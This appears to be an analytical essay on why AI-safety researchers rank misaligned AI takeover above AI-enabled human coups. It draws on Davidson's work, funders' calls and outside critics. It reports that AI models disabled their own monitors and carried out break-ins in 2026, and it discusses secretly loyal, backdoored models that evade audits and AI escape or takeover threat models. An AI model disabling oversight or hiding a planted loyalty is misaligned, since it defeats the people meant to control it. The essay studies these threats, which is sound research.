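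The main work on power grabs is *AI-Enabled Coups*, a long report that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025. Davidson's post summarised it.

In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, Davidson explained how military coups succeed, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so each tries to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore need to convince the army that they have already won, and a tenth of the army can be enough to do this. They capture a radio station and a few important buildings, announce that the generals support them, and count on everyone who disagrees to notice that nobody else is objecting.

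Davidson told 80,000 Hours that there were more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, though mostly outside mature democracies. In the United States, soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect other soldiers to be too, so a general who announced a coup would have trouble persuading anyone that it had succeeded. Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways AI could remove this protection.

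*Singular loyalty* means that AI systems openly obey one leader. A president could argue that military robots should follow the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do, and might be legally right, since the framers of the Constitution didn't anticipate robot armies. A leader could take power this way without a brilliant AI strategist or the loyalty of every robot. If 10% of the robots are loyal to the president and the other 90% do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% can win.

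*Secret loyalty* is the hidden kind that Dr. Reeves used in Davidson's story. The head of an AI company would probably need it, because he has no lawful claim to command an army. This kind is technically harder to achieve. If someone keeps a copy of the model, a new testing method could expose the plot five years later. The company's general-purpose AI would also have to pass its loyalty on to hundreds of specialised systems that control different weapons, while military contractors check the designs.

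*Exclusive access* means a few people have AI that nobody else can match. A company head has this by default, whereas a president would have to interfere in the company's work to get it. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a leader who diverted 1% of a company's computing power could have the equivalent of a million very capable people working out how to seize power. Their most obvious task would be to find a way to get loyal systems into the army.

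### Davidson's numbers

Davidson told AXRP's host that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, "but it's very made up", and gave about the same figure for AI takeover. He thinks it quite likely that a few people will control very powerful AI and will want somewhat more power. But a coup also requires someone to attempt something outrageous and succeed. He suggested two steps with a 40% chance each, which would come to 16%. He then wondered whether his answer should be higher, since a coup could come through either a company or a president.

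He gave the same 10% estimate in another interview, reproduced in Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, this time for the United States over the next 30 years. He would expect about 2% from existing political trends alone, so AI accounts for roughly eight of the ten points. Asked about the next five years, he didn't give a number, but he could imagine AI companies automating their research within three years, a few people controlling superintelligent AI a year later, and a seizure of power the year after that.

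These figures make a coup about as likely as a misaligned takeover, but a coup in one country, even the United States, is a smaller event than AI systems gaining power over humanity. As 80,000 Hours notes in its profile of power concentration, someone who seizes one government may still be a long way from making all the important decisions about the future. If a third of American coups led to that much control, Davidson's 10% would imply about a 3% chance of such an outcome, and misaligned takeover would again be about three times as likely.

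Davidson's ranking is more useful for the test than his percentages. He told AXRP that AI takeover is more important than coups, but that coups rank first for one more person choosing what to work on, once he accounts for neglectedness. The neglectedness explanation predicts this ranking, and Davidson leads the work on coups without claiming that takeover has become unlikely.

### New money, few people

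Similarly, 80,000 Hours still describes AI takeover as its top-rated problem in its profile of power concentration. Besides coups, the profile covers companies or countries that grow so rich that existing institutions stop mattering, and what it calls epistemic interference, in which people lose the ability to see what is happening and organise against it. AI advisers that slightly favour the company that built them could cause such interference even if nobody intended it. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about which of these mechanisms matters most.

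Several organisations began to support people who wanted to work on the problem. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns and gives grants on AI risk, had already run a programme called *Mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. One of the programme's projects is an index of how governments use AI to become more authoritarian. Forethought invited applications until February 2026 in *Expression of interest (power concentration)*. It encouraged people to apply even if they lacked the right expertise or had no concrete idea of what to do, which suggests that qualified applicants were scarce.

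The largest sign of change in 2026 is Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July. Longview, a funder with ties to effective altruism, expected typical grants to be between $100,000 and $2 million a year and to last 6 to 18 months. Two $2 million grants would match in a year the whole $4 million round that 80,000 Hours knew of in 2025. The Longview programme officer who announced the call in *New RFP on extreme power concentration* thought extreme power concentration might be one of the world's "most important and neglected problems".

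MacAskill wants the shift to go further. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), he proposes that about 15% of people in effective altruism should work mainly on problems outside the movement's traditional list, with the share rising to 30% or more over time. Human power grabs are one of these problems, along with the welfare of AI systems and the governance of space. He thinks making such a neglected area more concrete could be the most valuable thing a person can do.

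MacAskill also explains why people don't move to the newer problems. A technical safety researcher at some companies can start on about $1 million a year, including shares, while someone who campaigns in public earns far less and attracts more hostility. There are training programmes for alignment but almost none for the newer problems. He compares the situation with work on AI takeover around 2014, and expects that for a while many people will discuss these problems but few will work on them.

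One of his explanations is closer to path dependence. He writes that very few people are now trying to work out which new problems deserve attention, because most are busy with the ones they already have. This can keep the field's effort where it is even if they hold no mistaken beliefs about takeover.

### Reasons for the shift

Hutchinson's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, published on 19 May 2026, is the fullest attempt to explain the change. She asked people why longtermists had become more concerned about extreme power concentration relative to AI takeover, and separated reasons that justify the change from things that might only have caused it.

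Her first reason is that alignment looks more promising than some people expected. Ten years ago it seemed possible that AI wouldn't understand human goals at all. Models can now work out what someone wants from a short, vague request. When they do go wrong, people can often understand what they were trying to do, as when a model cheats to complete a task. Evidence like this can lower the probability of misaligned takeover while raising that of a human power grab, since obedient AI is also more useful to someone planning a coup.

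She also thinks AI has improved at a speed that suits people who want power. If AI went from nearly useless to superintelligent in days, nobody would have time to plan how to use it. If the change took many decades, governments could adapt. At a speed in between, a few ambitious people may see what is coming before institutions are ready.

Some made-up numbers show how a change of mind about speed could alter the comparison:

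| | Chance of takeover | Chance of a power grab | Belief ten years ago | Belief now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 30% | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| Years | 10% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Decades | 5% | 3% | 20% | 30% |

Ten years ago, someone with these beliefs would have put the probability of misaligned takeover at 19% and of a human power grab at about 6%. She would now put them at about 10.5% and 7.4%. Takeover's share of the combined probability falls from 76% to 59%.

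But the result depends heavily on the first row. Davidson treats very fast progress as a risk factor for coups, because it could put one company far ahead of everyone else. If a takeoff lasting days gave a 20% chance of a power grab instead of 5%, the same change of mind would lower takeover's share only from 58% to 54%. Davidson and Hutchinson may disagree less than it seems, because in Davidson's five-year scenario AI research is automated a year before superintelligence arrives, a pace Hutchinson would probably call medium-fast.

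Hutchinson's third reason is the US federal government, which she considers unusually hostile to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers than people might have expected at this stage. Davidson gave much the same reasons for his 10%. Unlike the evidence about alignment, this mainly concerns the risk of a human power grab.

She also mentions neglectedness. More people work on alignment than before, so an extra person there may achieve less.

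She then lists causes that could have changed people's minds without good reason. The United States has become more divided, which makes protecting democracy feel urgent. Many newer allies of the safety community don't think about the very long-run future and find concentrated power more plausible than extinction, so talking about concentrated power helps hold the coalition together. Events such as the turnover of OpenAI's board also drew attention to the ambitions of leading figures, even if people should have expected those ambitions all along.

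She may be too hard on that last cause. In 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive but couldn't keep him out. For anyone who had expected the board to prevail, this was new evidence about how well such checks work.

Hutchinson now gives risks other than extinction somewhat more priority than she used to, but she still isn't sure that power concentration and takeover are comparable. She also worries that she is partly following the general mood without fully understanding the reasons for it. Other people are probably doing the same but haven't said so.

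Some of her readers weren't sure that the change was as simple as she described. One agreed that it had happened over the past two years, but remembered effective altruists as less focused on extinction a decade ago than in about 2023. If so, part of the shift is a return to older interests. Another had started with a simple picture in which an all-powerful AI kills everyone, then added other dangers as he thought through the details, and he had assumed that the community did the same. If it did, people may have changed their estimates by thinking longer about old evidence, not because of any new event.

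### Sixteen people at a summit

MacAskill replied to Hutchinson with some evidence that priorities had changed. He had run a survey at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026, which asked people to rank nine areas. The combined ranking began:

1. AI-enabled concentration of human power
2. Risks from misaligned, power-seeking AI
3. AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making, tied with governance after human-level AI
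5. Biological risks

Only 16 people filled in the form. MacAskill attached "massive caveats" to the result because the sample was small and those who answered may have differed from those who didn't.

He combined the answers with Borda scores, which give an area more points the higher each person ranks it, so an area can win without being most people's first choice. Suppose first place among nine areas earns eight points, second place seven, and so on. If nine people rank takeover first and power concentration second, while seven rank power concentration first and takeover fifth, power concentration wins by 119 points to 100, although a majority preferred takeover.

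The question was also about where to put one more worker, not about probability. MacAskill asked people to imagine allocating "a highly capable person who could productively work on any area". Respondents could therefore put power concentration first because it is neglected, even if they thought misaligned takeover was much more likely.

Because the imaginary person can do anything, the wording also frees respondents from considering that most safety researchers are trained for alignment. Takeover came second under this wording, which fits the idea that skills help to keep effort on takeover even when people's priorities have moved. But 16 answers are weak evidence.

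### A threat model borrowed from takeover

Even if the field has accepted the new risk, it may have done so by making it resemble the old one. Davidson openly sets the two side by side:

| Misaligned takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|
| Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

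In work on human power grabs, secret loyalty takes the place of scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while it pursues its own goals. Researchers have also carried over their methods for studying scheming. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists building "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. The agenda also sorts secret loyalties by how much judgement the AI uses, from a fixed trigger that produces a fixed action to an AI that decides for itself when and how to help its secret master. From the outside, an AI of the latter kind would look almost exactly like a schemer.

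This is arguably an inherited habit. A political scientist starting from scratch might have begun with Venezuela or Hungary, where elected leaders openly removed the checks on their power over many years. Davidson discusses both countries, but he ends his summary with a story about hidden loyalties in a secretive AI project. He also suggests that fear of coups might persuade the world to slow AI development if fear of AI takeover doesn't, which would make the new risk an argument for an older goal.

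Some people link human power grabs more directly to misaligned takeover. One reader of Hutchinson's post suggested that totalitarian control of AI would be bad partly because a dictator might hand more power to a misaligned system. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* likewise saw an attempted coup as an easy opportunity for misaligned AI.

But secret loyalty does resemble scheming, and in one respect it is more plausible. A schemer has to develop its hidden goal by accident and work out alone how to pass every test, whereas someone who wanted a secretly loyal AI could put a huge research effort into installing the loyalty and training the AI to hide it. Davidson therefore expects secret loyalties to become possible before scheming does. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, report that people can already train simple versions into openly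 available models, and that audits which look only at a model's answers fail to detect them.

Human power grabs and misaligned takeover sometimes call for different defences, which suggests that one isn't just the other under a new name. For example, using several AI suppliers may protect better against human plotters than against misalignment. Suppose three companies supply AI to the army, seizing power requires all three companies' systems, and each company has a 20% chance of producing a corrupted one. If three separate plotters are responsible for the corruption, the chance that all three systems are corrupted is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, and the plotters would still have to agree on who should rule. If the corruption comes from a training method that all three companies use, the systems may all be misaligned together, and the chance could be close to 20%.

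Davidson makes the same point without numbers. He thinks even two independent companies would help a lot against coups, because their systems could audit each other, or one could control a robot while the other had the power to shut it down. This is an argument against merging all advanced AI development into a single national project. Someone who worries mainly about misaligned takeover might favour a merger, because it would end the race that tempts companies to neglect safety. Davidson thinks a carefully designed single project could still be safer than the current situation, with its weak rules, but he prefers several regulated projects.

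AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that a company head who can give an AI a secret loyalty has shown that AI can hide its goals, so he ought to fear that it is hiding some from him. Davidson wasn't convinced, because the company could keep its best tests away from the AI and train it to pass only the weaker tests that outsiders use. But he accepted that a plotter would have to push his AI into the army faster than rivals did, and that someone already afraid of misalignment might not dare, so fear of AI takeover may offer some protection against coups.

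Of the three risk factors, only secret loyalty closely resembles scheming. Singular loyalty is nearly the opposite of misalignment, because the robots do exactly what the president tells them. Similarly, two of Longview's twelve funding areas, secret loyalties and AI that follows the law, are close to alignment research, while most of the others concern matters such as autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, oversight of AI in government and computing capacity in democracies.

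Skills seem to better explain which topics technical researchers choose. Formation Research, a small group that studies how power or values could become permanently fixed, chose to focus on secret loyalties. *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* argues that the problem is important, tractable and neglected, and says there is "lots of concrete work" to do. It also calls many other ways to prevent extreme power concentration highly pressing. A group with technical skills can reasonably choose the part of the problem where it can run experiments, but if most groups do the same, the political parts will still have too few people working on them.

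### How the predictions did

| Explanation | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Path dependence | Little work on power grabs for about twenty years after Bostrom described them; secret loyalty modelled on scheming | Funders and prominent figures took up the subject within a few years; most of Longview's areas are political |
| Neglectedness | Davidson, MacAskill and Longview all appeal to it | Power grabs were already neglected long before the shift |
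| Following the odds | Hutchinson's three main reasons all bear on probability | Hardly any estimates from before and after |
| Skills | Technical groups chose secret loyalties; takeover came second when the summit survey set skills aside | Doesn't explain why priorities changed |
| Severity | Davidson suspects that human takeover would be worse | Hutchinson's reasons mostly concern likelihood |

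Longview funds work on surveillance, and 80,000 Hours ranks power concentration beside takeover, so the strong form of path dependence, in which the field can't recognize risks other than misaligned AI, is wrong. A weaker form is still plausible, in which people accept a new priority but their jobs, training and habits keep them working on the old one. MacAskill guesses that AI safety still received at least ten times as much effort as power concentration in May 2026.

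Neglectedness explains the shift better, since the people who led it argued for it in almost the terms this explanation predicts. But it is weaker at explaining the timing. Suppose that 50 people worked on alignment and two on power grabs in 2015, and that 1,000 and 40 did ten years later. The ratio is 25 to 1 both times, so neglect alone would have given as strong a reason to move in 2015 as in 2025.

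Something else must have changed, perhaps the odds, as Hutchinson thinks, or perhaps tractability. In 2016 Karnofsky had only a preliminary feeling that useful work on misuse was possible. 80,000 Hours can now name specific measures, such as audits for hidden loyalties and security that protects AI systems from a company's own staff. Several of these grew out of work on misalignment. Progress on misalignment may therefore have made it easier to work on preventing human power grabs, which could explain the timing even if nobody's estimate of the odds changed.

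The second half of 2026 offers a better test of whether the field's priorities follow its probabilities, because two of Hutchinson's reasons have become weaker since she wrote. The break-ins by Claude models and the OpenAI agents that disabled their monitors make alignment look less promising than it did in May. METR's November finding about how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is growing makes a very fast takeoff harder to dismiss. People who gave power grabs higher priority for Hutchinson's reasons should therefore have moved part of the way back. Christiano warned about takeover in November, but he had never stopped worrying about it, so his warnings are little evidence of what those people now think. Asking the 16 people from the summit again, this time for probabilities as well as priorities, would provide better evidence.

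The path dependence explanation will also be tested over the next two years. Its defenders and critics can both now point to the shortage of jobs, which would keep people from working on power concentration whatever they believed. Longview's grants should create some of those jobs. If the funding is available by 2028 and good positions stay empty while alignment programmes turn people away, it will be much harder to attribute the imbalance to a shortage of jobs.

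## Outside critics on ideology and lineage

The explanations so far come mostly from people in or close to the safety community. Outside critics say the community fears an AI takeover because of an ideology it inherited, or because the fear is useful to somebody.

Most of these critics are comparing AI catastrophes of every kind with the harm AI does now, such as biased hiring software or a wrongful arrest after a face recognition error, rather than comparing takeover with coups. So a critic can be right about the field without changing takeover's share of the risk. If someone puts takeover at 10% and human power grabs at 5%, takeover makes up 67% of the total. If a critic persuades her that both figures are ten times too high, she will lower them to 1% and 0.5%, and takeover's share will still be 67%. The share changes only if the criticism lowers one estimate by a larger proportion than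 the other.

### From transhumanism to AI safety

The best-known critics of the field's ideology are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movements they now criticise. Gebru and Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, trace the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can, to seven overlapping movements:

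- **T**ranshumanism: people should use technology to enhance themselves, for instance to live much longer.
- **E**xtropianism: humanity should spread into space and turn into new kinds of minds.
- **S**ingularitarianism: superhuman AI will arrive fairly soon and change everything.
- **C**osmism: much the same hopes as extropianism.
- **R**ationalism: the community around Yudkowsky and LessWrong.
- **E**ffective **a**ltruism.
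- **L**ongtermism.

Some of the links between these movements and AI safety are well documented. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a much less hostile history by Campos and Schiff, gives a similar account. Yudkowsky's institute began in 2000 with the aim of speeding up AGI and turned to its dangers in 2005. Its members talked with Bostrom on mailing lists about transhumanism and other topics for more than a decade before he published *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky also introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor.

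Other links are inferences. Gebru and Torres argue that the attitudes of twentieth-century eugenicists, such as racism and ableism, remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist. But we can't infer what researchers believe today from a shared intellectual ancestor without evidence about the researchers themselves.

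In an interview with the journalist Justin Hendrix, reported in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Torres also said that AGI would "almost certainly" not be a topic of discussion today if these ideologies had never existed. This is hard to test, but in 1951 Turing expected machines to take control, and in 1965 Good described an intelligence explosion, both before most of the seven movements existed.

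In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label captures some assumptions common in Silicon Valley, such as the belief that AI will largely determine the future. But it also covers people who disagree about nearly everything else. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will cause deaths. Their shared ideology therefore can't explain why only Yudkowsky fears a takeover.

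Gebru and Torres partly answer this. Torres told Hendrix that many employees of AI companies reject these ideas or don't know how close they are to them. Globaia, which published a digest of the paper, says the paper's claim is about the ideologies driving the race to build AGI. The paper is therefore mainly about why people want to build AGI, and only indirectly about why others fear it.

The lineage also does little to explain why AI takeover gets more attention than human power grabs. A transhumanist who hopes for a great future in space could lose it to a dictator as easily as to an AI, and Bostrom described both dangers in 2005. The seven movements may explain why the field expects superintelligence, but that expectation makes both dangers look more likely. Gebru and Torres complain that the race to build AGI leads to systems that "centralize power", which is closer to a worry about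 human power grabs than about AI takeover.

### Forums, grants and fellowships

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, focuses more on how the community works now than on its lineage. It examines four activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said the team had started with the FTX Future Fund, a grant programme backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The people they found had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and had read the same few books, including *Superintelligence*.

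Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that building the community and producing its research reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* there, and chooses a career after following debates on the forums. She takes a job building language models and reads safety research on the same forums in her spare time. The community that shaped her career has also taught her much of what she knows about the danger.

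Money brings in people who don't share the community's beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors had accepted grants that freed them from teaching and hadn't asked what the funder hoped to achieve. Others told Ahmed that they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which both papers appeared, said in the same interview that nonprofits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress.

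This is good evidence of how the beliefs spread, but not of whether they are wrong, since sound arguments can also spread through forums and fellowships. Ahmed and her colleagues also did not set out to measure what members believed before they joined, so their study can't separate people whom the community persuaded from people who were already worried.

Readers disagree about which belief the study is about. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes the study's description of safety researchers as people who want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events", which could include a coup or a war. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* reads the study as describing a culture focused mainly on the technical problem of aligning AI. If the second reading is right, the study supports the explanation based on skills and jobs, because a student who follows the usual path will end up working on alignment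 whichever danger she thinks is more likely.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a criticism aimed more directly at takeover. A group of researchers compared studies of scheming with the ape language research of fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behaviour. The group warned that safety researchers might over-interpret ambiguous behaviour as a sign of "rogue" AI. A bias like this would raise estimates of takeover but not of coups, which would increase takeover's share of the estimated risk.

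The bias sometimes favors the AI instead. Anthropic's first account of its models' break-ins in 2026 was too generous to the models. But Anthropic sells these models, so it has a reason to be lenient that an independent researcher doesn't.

The field also agrees less about takeover's share of the risk than critics tend to assume. *Transformer*, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of AI safety, warns of groupthink in a community where researchers and funders often live and work together. Yet a researcher who interviewed 17 experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) found more opposition than expected to the view that takeover is the main threat, though many held it. The 2020 survey also found wide disagreement about which catastrophe was most likely.

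*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials and disclose the results of adversarial tests, so that outsiders can challenge their work and reduce the risk of a monoculture. This should help with experiments on scheming, but it would help less with a private guess that takeover is 20% likely, because there are no materials to publish.

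### Cremer and Kemp on unrepresentative values

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at Oxford and Cambridge centres for the study of existential risk, so they weren't really outsiders. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) argues that this field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" made up of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should create as much well-being as possible, including by bringing more happy people into existence. Strong longtermism is the view that the far future can matter more than anything that happens now.

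These values affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" is an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes total utilitarianism. Of 760 transhumanists surveyed in 2007, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view can be true, but think it risky to let one small group's values guide decisions that affect everyone.

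The critics' point about values is fair, but it doesn't explain the emphasis on takeover. Bostrom's list of existential catastrophes includes a technologically mature civilisation that is flawed beyond repair, and a permanent world dictatorship would qualify. A techno-utopian therefore has good reason to fear a human power grab. However, someone who thinks only extinction has lasting effects has a reason to rank takeover higher.

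Their criticism of the field's methods is more relevant. They say researchers look for single hazards that could kill everyone, and give priority to speculative ones such as AI because nobody can rule out the story. Dangers that do their damage through other events become mere "risk factors". Cremer and Kemp have climate change in mind, but the same thing can happen among AI risks. Suppose takeover has a 5% chance in a peaceful world and a 10% chance if the great powers go to war, and that war has a 20% chance. Then

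chance of takeover = 80% × 5% + 20% × 10% = 6%.

A list of hazards would put all six points under takeover, although one of them exists only because of the risk of war. A list of ways to kill everyone would also leave out most power grabs, because a dictator usually wants people alive to rule.

Cremer and Kemp also noted that Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, one of the field's most widely read books, recommends research into aligned AGI instead of stopping or delaying AI. They suspected that the field was reluctant to give up a technology so central to its hopes. That suspicion fits the field less well now that Yudkowsky and others campaign to halt AI. Cremer and Kemp were also already worried in 2021 that extreme measures against catastrophe, such as the worldwide surveillance Bostrom had discussed, could help an authoritarian state and make a human power grab easier.

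When the paper came out, Cremer said some senior scholars had tried to stop its publication, mostly because they feared offending funders. She didn't know whether the fear was justified, and MacAskill responded by offering to help fund similar work. But even an unjustified fear can keep critics quiet and make a field look more united than it is.

### Superintelligence or normal technology

Other critics care less about the origins of the takeover idea than about whether it is right. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to learn to use new technology. They also distinguish what a system can do from how much power people give it. A hospital or an army can test an AI system on small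 tasks before trusting it with large ones, limit its permissions, monitor it and keep a way to shut it down. On this view, safety doesn't depend entirely on getting the system's goals right. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

Anyone who accepts this argument should lower their estimate for takeover by more than their estimate for power grabs. If people hand over power slowly and can take it back, it will be hard for an AI system to seize control. The same safeguards do less to stop a president who controls the army's AI systems and can decide who monitors them, although slow adoption would also delay robot armies. Narayanan and Kapoor include concentration of power and authoritarianism among AI's serious risks, but place them below the existential ones. They also oppose keeping advanced AI in a few hands for safety's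 sake, partly because that would concentrate power.

The main dispute is about how organisations behave under pressure. Carlsmith expects somebody to give unsafe systems influence for fear of losing to a rival. Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in caution and regulation. The events of 2026 give some support to both views. The misconfiguration behind the break-ins by Anthropic's models looks like an ordinary security failure with ordinary remedies. The case of the OpenAI agents that disabled their own monitoring is harder to describe that way, because monitoring is one of the safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

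Even critics of the takeover argument tend to draw conclusions about catastrophe as a whole. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) suggests that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI were weak, poverty, global health and climate change might deserve more attention relative to speculative future threats. But if the weak point is the claim that AI systems will seek power, a reader could just as well shift attention to coups, since those require only that a human seeks power.

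Jascha Bareis, Clemens Ackerl and Reinhard Heil (2026) reviewed the academic literature on AI and existential risk for the journal *AI and Ethics*. They searched two large databases, found 233 papers, and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that didn't fit. In those papers they found many bold but poorly supported claims, a habit of describing AI in human terms, and little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Some authors they reviewed link loss of control to machine consciousness, and one dates AI's long-term effects from the moment machines become self-conscious.

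This is a serious criticism of those papers, but most of it doesn't apply to the safety community's main arguments. Neither Christiano's nor Carlsmith's argument depends on machines being conscious. Bareis and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work, while the field has made much of its case in forum posts and reports, which they acknowledge dominate the debate. The review also can't show how much academics worry about takeover compared with coups, because Bareis and colleagues searched for terms such as "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI".

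Bareis and colleagues have better evidence that fear of catastrophe has reached politics. In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The center also helped draft a California bill, later vetoed, that would have made companies responsible for reducing catastrophic harm from their models. But extinction and catastrophic harm could both come from causes other than takeover. Bareis and colleagues are less convincing when they count Andreessen's ties to Vice President Vance as a success for the existential-risk agenda, since Andreessen opposes slowing AI down.

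### Who gains from talk of takeover

Critics also charge that takeover talk serves somebody's interests. A company that says its product might take over the world is also saying that the product is very powerful. *Transformer* calls it "safety-washing" when company leaders warn of disaster and then argue that they must build the technology quickly, before less responsible people do. Ahmed complained to Hendrix that policymakers who listen to people with speculative fears have less time for problems with solutions they could test now.

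The evidence on whether AI companies use fear to sell their products is mixed. A former OpenAI employee told *Transformer* that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything unflattering. A former researcher there said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. These accounts seem to count against the idea that fear sells the product, though a company might welcome vague talk of future superintelligence while suppressing an awkward result about its current model.

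The charge about profit also fits poorly with the one about ideology. Torres thinks the profit motive explains half or less of what the leading AI companies do, because their founders believe superintelligence will transform the world. If so, their warnings may well be sincere. People can believe something and also profit from it, but the profit motive is less needed to explain the warnings if belief already explains much of what the companies do.

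One form of the argument from interest would apply to takeover in particular. Companies that employ many safety researchers have a reason to prefer a story about rogue AI, in which they can present themselves as the public's protectors, to one about a coup, in which their chief executives may be the main suspects. This seems plausible, but these critics don't show that any company has steered researchers away from studying power grabs. The argument also couldn't explain how the emphasis began, since Yudkowsky was writing about takeover years before these companies existed.

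In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen calls it "too glib" to explain people's views on AI risk by self-interest. He points out that many prominent people who fear AI have made large financial sacrifices, sometimes giving up fortunes they could have made by building it. He adds that the sceptics, however much they want money and power, want to stay alive even more. The sacrifices are good evidence that the fear is sincere, but not that it is correct. The evidence of sincerity is weaker for someone whose safety job at an AI company pays about $1 million a year.

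### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the most obvious counterexamples to the claim that fear of takeover is an inherited ideology. Neither needed the safety community for a career or a reputation, since both had spent decades in mainstream machine learning and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

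They aren't fully independent of it, however. Open Philanthropy was funding Bengio's group years before he became one of the best-known people warning about AI, and Hinton spoke out when the arguments were already famous. Experience with neural networks doesn't settle the question, since Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, dismisses the idea of takeover. Hinton and Bengio are evidence that someone can come to fear takeover without a background in transhumanism, but we can't infer from them how often a typical machine-learning researcher would, because they are well known partly for having changed their minds. Both also warn about people misusing AI, so they are poor evidence that takeover deserves most of the weight.

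### Catastrophe without a rogue AI

A critic can reject the safety community's outlook and still expect catastrophe. Brennan quotes Torres as saying that at the current pace of technology a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if", and notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research. Yudkowsky also wants AI development to stop, although he and Torres agree on little else.

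Nielsen goes further and challenges the weight given to takeover. He thinks the basic danger of superintelligent AI is the power it would give people, whether or not it escaped their control. A system that understands biology deeply enough to cure diseases could also help a doomsday cult design a virus. Developers can train it to refuse, but others can undo the training. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus.

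He concludes that people who find a rogue AI implausible often dismiss the whole danger, when they should dismiss only one form of it. He also concludes that much alignment research may make things worse, because it speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities without better protecting the world against them. If he is right, the field has put too much of its effort into alignment and should assign a larger share of the probability to misuse.

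His argument is strongest if many people can get superintelligent AI and if cheap ways to kill billions exist, and neither is certain. A government or company that kept the most capable systems to itself would greatly hinder the cult, but it would also be better placed to seize power.

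## Whether a belief's origin counts against it

If founding texts, neglectedness and skills fully explain why the safety community concentrates on misaligned takeover, an outsider may learn very little from that emphasis about which route to catastrophe is most likely. It wouldn't follow that takeover is unlikely. Philosophers call arguments that challenge a belief by explaining its origin *debunking arguments*, and they have worked out in some detail what such arguments can and can't show.

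### Causes and reasons

Someone who rejects a belief merely because of where it came from commits the *genetic fallacy*. According to Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term in 1934. Four years later Hans Reichenbach insisted that how people discover a theory is a separate question from whether they are justified in accepting it. He had lost his post in Berlin in 1933, and he seems to have drawn the distinction partly to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories, including his, for their "Jewish origin".

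Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had an agonising skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease led Marx to write about alienation, a critic of his views still has to find something wrong with the reasons he gave.

But origins sometimes do matter. If a woman learns that she holds a belief only because of a coin flip, she should give it up, since the coin would have landed the same way whatever the facts were. Kahane breaks arguments like this into two premises:

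- Causal premise: some process explains why a person holds the belief.
- Epistemic premise: that process doesn't track the truth.

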